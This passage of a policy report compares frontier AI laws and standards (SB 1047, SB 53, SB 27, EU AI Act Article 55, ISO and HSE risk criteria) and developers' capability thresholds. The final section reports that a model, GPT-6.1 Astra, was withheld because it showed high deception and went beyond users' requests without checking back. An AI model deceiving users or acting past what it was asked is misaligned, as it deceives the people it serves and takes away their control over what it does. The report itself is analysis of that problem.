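SB 1047, which Goodwin describes as a stricter version of SB 53, would have let courts judge a developer against an outside standard. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a model, a developer would also have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely.

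Suppose every other leading developer lets its testers use the software tools that real attackers would use, but Tarn does not, and Tarn's framework never mentions such tools. Tarn has still followed its own framework, as SB 53 requires, but under SB 1047 a court could have found that a careful developer would have run the better test. SB 1047 would have required Tarn to take the precautions that a reasonable developer would take, not to prevent every disaster.

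The drawback of a reasonable care standard is that nobody knows exactly what it requires in an industry with a handful of companies and few settled practices. Courts often look at what similar companies do, which works poorly if all of them are careless. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 for other reasons. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and computing power instead of considering whether people used them in high-risk settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

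The New York bill that Hochul criticised contained a related rule, which would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed the rule before it could take effect, so two states have now considered a broad duty of this kind and dropped it.

It is debatable whether SB 1047's duty of reasonable care is stronger than Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The EU requires more routine work and lets the AI Office object before anything goes wrong. SB 1047 is stronger in that a developer could complete all its paperwork and still be in breach because its precautions were not good enough.

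### Obeying limits set by the state

SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would leave much less to the developer's own judgement. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. California's Office of Emergency Services could then limit the computing power used for frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay or restrict the use of new models to automate AI research.

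Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and the state caps research and development at half of them. Using 60,000 for research would breach the cap, no matter how careful the developer was or how safe its models turned out to be. But if the developer bought another 100,000 chips, it could double its research without breaching the cap. A proportional limit therefore slows a company only if its total computing power grows slowly. Mowshowitz says the bill could also lead to overall speed limits and even absolute limits on how capable models become.

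These limits depend on categories that companies could dispute. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, so a developer would have reason to count the work as risk reduction. A state official would need considerable expertise to judge whether that was fair. Mowshowitz supports the bill but would not have supported one like it a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now considers that risk worth taking because he thinks recursive self-improvement could begin in less than a year.

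AB 1 includes a narrower power of the same sort. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. A developer would normally manage its own risks, and the state would step in only in an emergency. That seems easier to justify than permanent limits on research, if regulators can recognise an emergency in time, which is far from certain.

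### How the duties compare

| Law or policy | Status in December 2026 | Main duty | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No law specific to frontier models | Voluntary commitments and testing | Nothing specific to frontier models |
| China's generative AI rules | In force since August 2023 | Assess security and register before offering public services that could sway opinion | Offering such a service without doing so |
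| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | A missing document or report, a misleading statement, or a departure from the framework |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | As in California, in more detail; report within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | As in California, or operating without a statement |
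| Illinois | Most duties from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | As in California; report within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement; hire an auditor yearly | As in New York, or skipping the audit |
| US federal draft | Not yet introduced | Address and disclose catastrophic risks | Depends on the final text |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Assess and mitigate risks; run an incident response system; report to the ministry | Failing to do these things |
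| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duties began in August 2025 | Assess and mitigate systemic risk; report incidents; secure the model | Inadequate work, whatever the framework says |
| California AB 1 | Bill | Assess and address severe risks before internal use or release; obey emergency orders | Skipping these steps or ignoring an order |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Take reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Less care than a reasonable developer would take |
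| California SB 27 | Bill | Report how computing power is divided; obey state limits | Exceeding a limit or not reporting |

South Korea's duty, as written, resembles the EU's. Developers of AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP must manage risks throughout each system's life.

China's 2023 rules regulate generative AI services that companies offer to the public, rather than the models themselves. They focus on security and the content these services produce. The rules would mostly not cover a powerful model that a Chinese company used only internally. Chinese developers have separately made voluntary promises about frontier risks.

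The UK relies on voluntary cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release when developers agree to give it access. A developer that stopped cooperating might damage its reputation but would not break any law on frontier AI.

Many countries lack firm arrangements for some of these duties. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

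The US federal draft, called the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years and require large developers to take steps to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Its effect would depend heavily on the meaning of "address" and "development". If "address" means that developers must reduce the risks, the federal duty could be stronger than SB 53's. If "development" includes releasing a model and reporting incidents, the draft would override most of the state duties in the table and replace several detailed laws with one fairly general one. The draft would almost certainly block SB 27, which limits research itself.

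The three state laws already allow for a milder federal role. A developer can meet a state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state recognises as roughly as strict as its own, or stricter. Illinois will recognise a federal rule only if the rule also requires independent audits.

### A strict framework and an empty one

Imagine two large developers. Strict Co.'s framework gives outside experts 20 working days to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and bars release if they find a serious problem. The experts had only 18 days to test its latest model. They found nothing, and Strict Co. released it.

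Vague Co.'s framework covers the same topics in two pages. Under it, the company "may" consult outsiders, sets thresholds "where appropriate", and applies whatever safeguards its managers think suitable. Vague Co. complied with this framework when it ran a short internal test, hired nobody from outside, and released a model of similar ability.

In California, only Strict Co. has clearly broken the law. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so the attorney general would probably seek very little for two missing days, or ignore them. The attorney general could argue that Vague Co.'s document is not a framework, because the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols". That argument might succeed against two pages of good intentions, but it would be much weaker if Vague Co. described a real but feeble procedure for each topic.

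New York would treat Strict Co. the same way but could be tougher on Vague Co., whose two pages do not describe anything "in detail". The state could also write rules about what a framework must contain. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor would report whether each company had "substantially complied" with the law. Strict Co. could pass, although the penalty section makes no exception for small lapses. Vague Co. might pass too, but the auditor would also have to assess its internal controls, and the published report could embarrass the company.

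The result is reversed in the EU. Vague Co. has probably breached Article 55, because a short internal test is a poor assessment of a biological risk. Strict Co. has departed from its framework, which matters if it signed the Code, but 18 days of expert testing may well be adequate. South Korea's law points to the same result, as would AB 1 and SB 1047. SB 27's limits on research would apply equally to both companies. In the UK and China, neither company's framework would itself create a legal duty, so whether the company followed it would make little difference.

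The example shows that the disclosure laws give companies a bad incentive to be vague. Suppose a framework contains 40 precise promises, and the company has a 2% chance of breaking each one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that it breaks at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. With only five promises, it is about 10%. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise Strict Co. to write a framework more like Vague Co.'s. The penalties are small for companies of this size, which weakens both the incentive to be vague and the incentive to keep promises.

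### The case for "trust but verify"

Ziosi and co-authors defend SB 53's general approach as "trust but verify". Lawmakers who write a rule too early may entrench a bad policy, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. SB 53 trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them. Governments can then check what the companies say and use what they learn to write better laws. The think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

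This defence reasonably answers the problem of Vague Co. Vague Co.'s two pages are public, so customers, journalists and its own staff can compare them with Strict Co.'s framework. The next legislature can cite those pages when it proposes minimum requirements. Before SB 53, Vague Co. could have published nothing, and Strict Co. could have quietly abandoned its promises after a bad quarter.

Critics can reply that the law relies heavily on trust and includes little verification. SB 53 doesn't require independent audits or give the state power to test models. Officials see summaries that the developer wrote. Ziosi and co-authors themselves think that California needs better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. Public comparison also works slowly, and only if customers care. A bank choosing between two equally capable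 models may buy the cheaper one.

Disclosure was a sensible first step in 2025, but the case for stopping there is weak now that AI agents have broken into real companies' systems. Lawmakers could keep the flexible approach and still set a minimum, for example by requiring outside testing for the most severe risks but letting the developer choose the test. They could also be more lenient when a company breaks its own commitment but still exceeds that minimum. Strict Co. would then have little to fear from promising 20 days of testing if the law required ten.

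Coglianese and Crum suggest regulating an AI system more strictly if it has a bad record, through closer monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results or regulatory approval of the company's plan. Under this approach, Strict Co. could keep writing its own framework, but Vague Co. would need the state's approval for its next one if its model caused serious trouble.

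## Risk management standards and their legal force

When a law lets developers design their own controls, someone still has to define what good controls are. Other industries mainly use standards for this. A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out common rules or guidance agreed by consensus among its members. Companies can ignore a standard unless a law, contract or court gives it force.

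### One threat, step by step

Most risk management standards describe roughly the same process. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives an example of a threat that a developer could apply this process to. In the example, criminal gangs use a frontier model to attack small organisations with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The model collects email addresses, writes the malicious software and composes messages that trick staff into opening it.

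Suppose the victims are small medical clinics, and one successful attack in ten delays someone's treatment long enough to harm them seriously. Tarn, the invented developer from earlier sections, might manage the risk like this:

1. Tarn sets the scope and the criteria. It decides to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and to go ahead only if the model would add no more than two serious injuries a year.
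2. It identifies how the harm could happen. One technique starts with the result, such as a clinic that cannot open its patient records, and works backwards through the possible causes.
3. It analyses the risk by estimating how often gangs would attack, how often they would succeed, and how many patients would suffer.
4. It evaluates the risk by comparing the estimate with its limit of two injuries.
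5. It treats the risk by adding safeguards, and then repeats the analysis and the evaluation.
6. It reviews the result after release by comparing real attacks with its predictions.

With invented figures, the analysis might look like this:

| | Attacks per year | Success rate | Successful attacks | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 5 |
| Model without safeguards | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
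| Model with safeguards | 1,200 | 5% | 60 | 6 |

Without safeguards the model adds 15 injuries a year, so Tarn cannot release it. With safeguards it adds one, which is within the limit. Tarn has to set the limit before seeing the results, because otherwise it could choose a limit that its model met.

### What the main documents are for

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes most of the relevant standards, often jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes its own voluntary framework.

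| Document | Purpose |
|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Managing any kind of risk in any organisation |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Helping the writers of other standards deal with safety |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Applying ISO 31000 to AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Running a management system for AI, including policies, roles and records |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Helping organisations that build or use AI to govern, map, measure and manage its risks |

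ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the five that auditors can certify a company against, because it sets requirements while the others give guidance. A certificate shows that the company has working procedures for managing AI, but not that any particular model is safe.

Guide 51 ranks ways to reduce risk. Designers should first try to make the product inherently safe, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings to users, since guards can fail and people ignore warnings. For Tarn, inherently safe design might mean removing material about hacking from the training data. Training the model to refuse requests and monitoring its users are closer to guards.

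This ranking is hard to apply to a frontier model. Ziosi and colleagues report emerging evidence that filtering training data can keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects, but works less well against simpler tendencies such as abusive language. A model with no knowledge of software flaws would also be a poor coding assistant. Tarn would probably have to rely mostly on guards, which Guide 51 describes as less dependable.

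### Risk to the company or risk to people

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the objectives of the organisation that uses the standard. The effect can be good, such as higher sales than expected. Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The two definitions can lead a company to opposite decisions about the same model.

Suppose Tarn's objective is profit. Without safeguards, the model would bring in $500 million a year. Few clinics could trace an attack to Tarn, so it expects to pay only $1 million a year in legal costs. Under ISO 31000, Tarn could record a $1 million risk and accept it. It could also buy insurance, because the standard counts transferring a risk as a way of treating it. The insurance would protect Tarn but wouldn't prevent any attacks. Tarn would have followed the process correctly, and the model would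 still lead to 15 more injured patients a year.

The problem gets worse as the harm grows. One technique in IEC 31010, a companion standard on risk assessment methods, measures how much risk an organisation can bear without endangering its stability. Every disaster large enough to bankrupt Tarn looks the same by this measure, so the judgment-proof problem also appears in the company's own risk register.

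Someone who knows only that Tarn follows ISO 31000 cannot tell whether Tarn is protecting patients or its profits, because the standard lets a company choose its objectives. Tarn could adopt the objective that no patient comes to harm, and ISO/IEC 23894 tells companies to consider affected communities and society at large. Most companies also want to obey the law, so a legal duty to reduce systemic risk would become one of Tarn's objectives. In each case, the protection would come from the law or from Tarn's good intentions.

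The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system in high-risk AI. It ruled the standard unsuitable because the standard and the Act had "foundational differences" in their approaches to risk.

Guide 51 is a better starting point for societal risk, but discrimination and the loss of public trust are hard to express as a probability and a severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues take the order of the steps from ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 but give priority to Guide 51 for the content of each step. This combination is sensible for cyberattacks and biological weapons but less complete for the diffuse harms on the EU's longer list.

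### How developers compare with the standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares these standards with the 2025 safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. The frameworks were weakest on the early steps of risk management. Under the standards, a company should search widely for risks and record the limits of its knowledge, but most of the frameworks started from a fixed list of risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They usually did not define risk and gave little reason for where they set their thresholds. Anthropic was among the clearest, explaining that it had loosely modelled its levels on US rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

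OpenAI considered a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Meta's criteria were similar but omitted measurability. A filter like OpenAI's keeps a safety team's work manageable, but it can exclude serious dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. It also excludes harms that build up slowly but could later be reversed.

All five companies relied heavily on testing what a model can do, but the frameworks rarely explained how a test result translates into a likelihood or severity of harm. For example, Tarn might find that its model solves 70% of a set of hacking problems and still not know whether gangs would attack 1,200 clinics or 2,000.

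The frameworks went further than the standards in other respects. Anthropic and Microsoft ran quick checks for early signs of a dangerous ability and used them to decide when to test more thoroughly, a practice that general standards rarely mention. Some frameworks provided for outside testing and incident reporting, while ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly address incident reporting. Ziosi and colleagues concluded that future standards should combine the two approaches. The comparison used only what companies had published, so a developer might do more or less in private than its framework suggests.

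The 2026 study looked beyond these five companies. Its authors reviewed the research on each step of the process and sorted the unsolved problems into three types:

- **Lack of consensus.** Researchers don't yet agree on the science or the technique. For example, nobody has settled how much access outside testers need to a model, or how to give it to them without risking theft or misuse.
- **Misalignment with established risk management.** Developers' practice conflicts with the usual methods, or the technology strains them. Thresholds based on a model's abilities are an example, since other safety-critical industries set theirs by the likelihood and severity of harm.
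- **Shortcomings in implementation.** People broadly agree on what to do but don't do it well. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, although standards tell them to look beyond intended use.

The study identifies who is best placed to work on each problem but deliberately proposes no solutions. Its classification is still useful to a regulator because each type of problem calls for a different response. Researchers have to resolve a lack of consensus, standards bodies can address a misalignment, and a regulator can act on poor implementation immediately.

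Ziosi and colleagues list ten problems in planning, the step where a company sets its scope, objectives and criteria, and attribute none of them to a lack of scientific consensus. They attribute five of the eleven problems in risk analysis to it. Companies can therefore fairly say that the science is too immature to estimate some risks reliably, but this is a much weaker excuse for failing to list foreseeable misuses.

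### The presumption of conformity

A voluntary standard has the most legal force in the EU when it becomes a harmonised standard, under a procedure that lawmakers have used for products since 1985. The law sets the essential requirements and leaves the technical details to standards. The Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the listed standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means it is taken to have met the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise.

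Companies can still comply in another way, but they then have to prove that it works. The EU's Court of Justice has therefore held that harmonised standards "form part of EU law" even though private organisations write them, according to the European Ombudsman's September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The European Commission notes that a standard has this status only once it appears in the Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a listed standard, and the Commission can withdraw it.

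The Code of Practice for general-purpose models carries less legal force than a harmonised standard. Article 55 of the AI Act allows developers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but it presumes conformity only for those who follow a harmonised standard. Suppose a developer tests its model exactly as the Code describes, and the AI Office thinks the tests were too weak. The developer can offer its adherence to the Code as evidence, but the AI Office can still find a breach. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard, the AI Office would have to overcome the presumption that the developer had complied.

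A developer that signs the Code gets considerable reassurance, though not a legal guarantee. The Commission has endorsed the Code, so it would be awkward for its own AI Office to penalise a company that had followed it faithfully. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

### Why frontier models have no harmonised standard

Article 40 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request standards for general-purpose models (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). Its request so far covers only high-risk AI systems. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying standards for general-purpose models to test the Code first.

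Even the standards for high-risk systems have been slow to arrive. The Commission first asked for them in May 2023. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European organisations writing them, set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The first, EN 18286, reached the Official Journal in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers quality management, the subject for which the Commission had rejected ISO/IEC 42001.

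More than three years passed between the request and that first listing. A developer releasing a major model every 110 days, the rate cited earlier in the discussion of internal audits, would release about 11 in that time. EU lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). But the duties for frontier models are already enforceable, so their developers have to comply without a harmonised standard.

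The international standards ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 date from 2023 and mainly address narrow AI systems. ISO reviews its standards only every five years. In 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework. The profile covers misuse and how people interact with these systems, but it is also voluntary.

The Commission has some reason to be cautious. Its checklist for harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests and for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Tests of frontier models do not yet meet these criteria, because small changes in how a tester phrases a question can change the result. A standard written today might give developers a presumption of conformity for tests that later prove unreliable. While the methods improve, the Commission can interpret or update the Code faster than a standard. This reasoning applies less well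 to planning and governance, where a lack of science is not the obstacle, so a standard for those could come sooner.

### Promises to follow a standard

US law has no general equivalent of the presumption of conformity, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The act doesn't specify which standards, or require developers to adopt any.

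A standard can still become binding if a developer promises in its own framework to follow it, because departing from that framework is a breach. How useful the promise is depends on the standard. ISO/IEC 23894 consists of guidance on what a company should consider, so Tarn could promise to follow it and rarely do anything that clearly breaks that promise. A promise to keep a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is easy to check, but the certificate shows little about whether Tarn's model can help a gang attack a clinic. A promise to follow a specific standard for testing hacking ability would be much more useful, because it would be both checkable and informative.

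### Standards in court

Negligence law can give a standard some force even against a company that never agreed to follow it. A US court deciding whether a company took reasonable care will often look at published standards and at what similar companies do. A federal appeals court explained in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that this evidence is not conclusive.

In March 1928 two tugs were towing barges of coal up the US east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed the weather reports that had sent other tugs to shelter. Radios were cheap, but most tug owners did not provide them. Judge Learned Hand held the tug owners liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to what is prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

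The ruling matters in an industry where a handful of companies copy one another. According to the 2026 study, developers often set thresholds without a safety margin for errors in their tests. If Tarn left out a margin and someone then used its model to attack a clinic, Tarn could show that its competitors had left one out too, but a court could still decide that a margin was cheap and obviously necessary.

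Courts can also use a standard against a company that ignored it. If a standard told developers to test models with the tools that real attackers use, and Tarn skipped those tests, the clinic's lawyer would have strong evidence. ISO 31000 would help less because it is too general to show whether a particular test was good enough. The clinic would still have to prove the other elements of negligence. Standards therefore have a real but unpredictable influence in negligence law, and a company learns how much they mattered only after someone has been hurt.

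### Who writes the standards

Companies send many of the experts who write standards, so an industry can help write the rules that regulators later apply to it. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large technology companies dominated the committee drafting the AI Act's standards. It also objected that the public could not see the committee's minutes or find out who employed its experts.

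The European Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the result. It cited a questionnaire indicating that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. It also gives grants to groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in standards work. The small business group leads the working group for the AI risk management standard.

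The headcount offers limited reassurance, partly because an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, so the complaint asked for consultants to name their clients. The Commission could not check for such ties because it had no official data on the experts' employers. The headcount is also a poor measure of influence. A large company can pay several engineers to attend meetings for years, while the Commission concedes that the groups it funds still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

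The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026) found no maladministration. The decision accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards organisations to be more open. The review appears to have some force, since the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 and found several problems when it examined the drafts in February 2025. But it is limited, because Commission officials attend the committee as non-voting observers and cannot rewrite the technical content.

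The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has suggested giving public bodies a larger role. The Commission could write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", to cover safety and fundamental rights where the standards fall short. A new benchmarking institute could take on questions that the committee avoids or answers badly. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

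The argument from expertise is strong for technical questions but weak for questions about how much risk to accept. Tarn's engineers know better than any official whether a test of hacking ability works, but they have no special knowledge of how many injured patients society should accept in return for a better coding assistant. This suggests that public authorities should set the limits and industry should help design the methods. Dividing the work this way is more necessary for frontier models, because most of the relevant experts work for a few companies.

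Technical choices can decide whether a model meets the limit. Tarn's model passed because Tarn assumed that its safeguards would hold the success rate of attacks at 5%. At 7%, the gangs would succeed 84 times a year and harm about eight patients, three more than without the model. Tarn would then have to hold back the release. A committee that wrote 5% into a standard would be making a decision about patients' safety, even if the figure looked like a detail of method. The public therefore has good reason to want to know who argued for it and who employed them.

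## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

Tarn could release its coding assistant because the model stayed within a limit Tarn had chosen itself, two extra serious injuries a year. The owner of a British chemical plant has less freedom because the safety regulator has published figures for how much risk is too much.

### Three bands of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, sorts risks into three bands:

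- **Unacceptable.** The company must reduce the risk or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue.
- **Tolerable.** People put up with the risk for the sake of a benefit such as jobs or electricity. In return they expect the company to assess it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable, and review it periodically.
- **Broadly acceptable.** The risk is so small that people would treat it as trivial in daily life. HSE usually asks for nothing more.

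HSE gives figures for the boundaries where the harm is death:

| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Death of a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | No figure given |

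The last row came from a political decision. Experts estimated the risk of a major accident at the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, to the people living nearby. Parliament discussed their reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable once the companies had made improvements. HSE based its criterion on that judgement. HSE describes all these figures as guidelines and expects people to apply them with common sense.

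### As low as reasonably practicable

A company in the tolerable band still has to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The usual test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner can refuse a precaution only if it shows that this burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

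Gross disproportion requires a company to take some precautions that cost more than they are worth, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would let it refuse. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was written for inspectors of major chemical sites. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and mentioned a suggestion that companies might have to spend up to ten times the benefit, with the multiple rising as the risk approached the unacceptable band.

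Suppose Tarn could prevent two deaths a year by hiring people to review suspicious accounts. The benefit would be £3.3 million a year. Tarn might well have to hire the reviewers if they cost £10 million, about three times the benefit, but it could refuse if they cost £100 million, about 30 times the benefit.

Under this system the company does the calculation, but it must prove its case to a regulator or court that may disagree. The company can begin without a precise estimate of the risk, because HSE expects it to follow established good practice whatever its estimate shows. According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, the three bands apply even to risks that nobody can quantify.

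### Fifty deaths at a plant and fifty from a model

California, New York and Illinois also use a threshold of about 50 people, so the British limit is a natural one to apply to a frontier model. If Tarn's model were held to the same limit as a chemical plant, Tarn could keep it running only if the yearly chance of a disaster with 50 deaths was no more than 1 in 5,000 (0.02%). A developer that estimated the chance at 1 in 1,000 would be five times over the limit and would have to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, however useful the model was.

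The comparison exposes a gap in the state laws. HSE's criterion combines a number of deaths with a frequency, while SB 53 has only a number of victims. The act does not specify how likely an incident must be to count as a "material" risk, or what likelihood is unacceptable. The British figure shows that a government can decide how often a disaster of this size is tolerable. Nobody has a defensible estimate of the chance that a frontier model will cause one, so the figure cannot be used to show that any model exceeds the limit.

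The comparison fails in several ways. HSE's limit applies to a single industrial activity, such as everything one company runs on one site, and AI has no obvious equivalent. If the limit applied to each model, 20 models that only just met it would together carry a risk of about 1 in 250 a year.

An explosion can also kill only the people near it, whereas a model's worst case has no such boundary. HSE's guidance for inspectors extended the criterion to larger accidents by assuming that a disaster ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare:

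| Deaths in one event | Highest tolerable frequency |
|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 a year |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 a year |
| 5 million or more | 1 in 500 million a year |

No test of a model could support a claim like the one in the last row. Engineers at a chemical plant can start from records of how often valves and tanks fail, but attackers choose their targets and adapt to defences. HSE limits the criterion to major industrial installations and warns that it may not suit a burst dam or a crush at a sports ground. Lawmakers should therefore be wary of copying the figure into an AI law. An outer limit combined with a duty to keep reducing the risk is easier to transfer.

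### How AI laws avoid setting a number

Neither the EU nor any of the three states has set a tolerable frequency. Under Commitment 4 of the Code of Practice, developers write their own acceptance criteria for judging whether a risk is low enough to go ahead. For each systemic risk, a developer defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the current model has reached. The developer can use a different kind of criterion where tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four compulsory risks.

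The developer then has to explain why its criteria keep the risks acceptable, both individually and together. It must leave a safety margin because its tests may miss some of the model's abilities, the model may improve later, and users may bypass the safeguards. Until it judges the risks acceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. It must also disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision, and by what process.

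The European Commission published the Code without defining "acceptable", and developers can express an estimated risk as a word such as "moderate". The AI Office can object that a company's criteria are inappropriate, but it has no published limit to compare them with. The US state laws constrain developers less, because no official has to agree that a developer's thresholds are strict enough.

### What developers publish

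Most developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they apply stronger safeguards. The table compares thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's comes from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet EU and California law. The others come from frameworks the companies published in 2025.

| Developer | Threshold | What happens at the threshold |
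|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards must bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level before release |
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Stronger safeguards and security |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Stronger security, and a reviewed safety argument before release |
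| Meta | The model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack | Development stops until safeguards reduce the risk |

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the baseline. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, so the model can cross the threshold even if a rival already offers the same help. Meta's threshold uses the word "uniquely", so a model that only matches its rivals may not meet it. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a limit on risk, because it refers to expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity, but it gives no figure.

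OpenAI also uses two definitions of severe harm. Its governance framework counts incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, much as California law does. The *Preparedness Framework*, its older internal policy, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A disaster that killed 500 people would meet the first definition but not the second. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

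The governance framework describes OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation as "exploratory" and sets out no tiers for it, although the Code requires tiers for four risks, including this one. Theframework is a public summary, so the version the AI Office receives may contain more.

OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence rather than treating a good test score as proof of safety, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. This caution is sensible, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework permits release when the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels" without specifying those levels. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

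Crossing even the top threshold does not necessarily stop a release. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, although it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

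OpenAI's earlier policy had ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", as Fortune (2025) reported. The two positions may be consistent, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while "Critical" describes what the model can do. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI now accepts more risk or has better safeguards, since neither limit was a number. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the policy because its models were approaching or reaching the top thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Updating an old policy is reasonable, but a threshold offers less protection if the company can revise it just as its models reach it.

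### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

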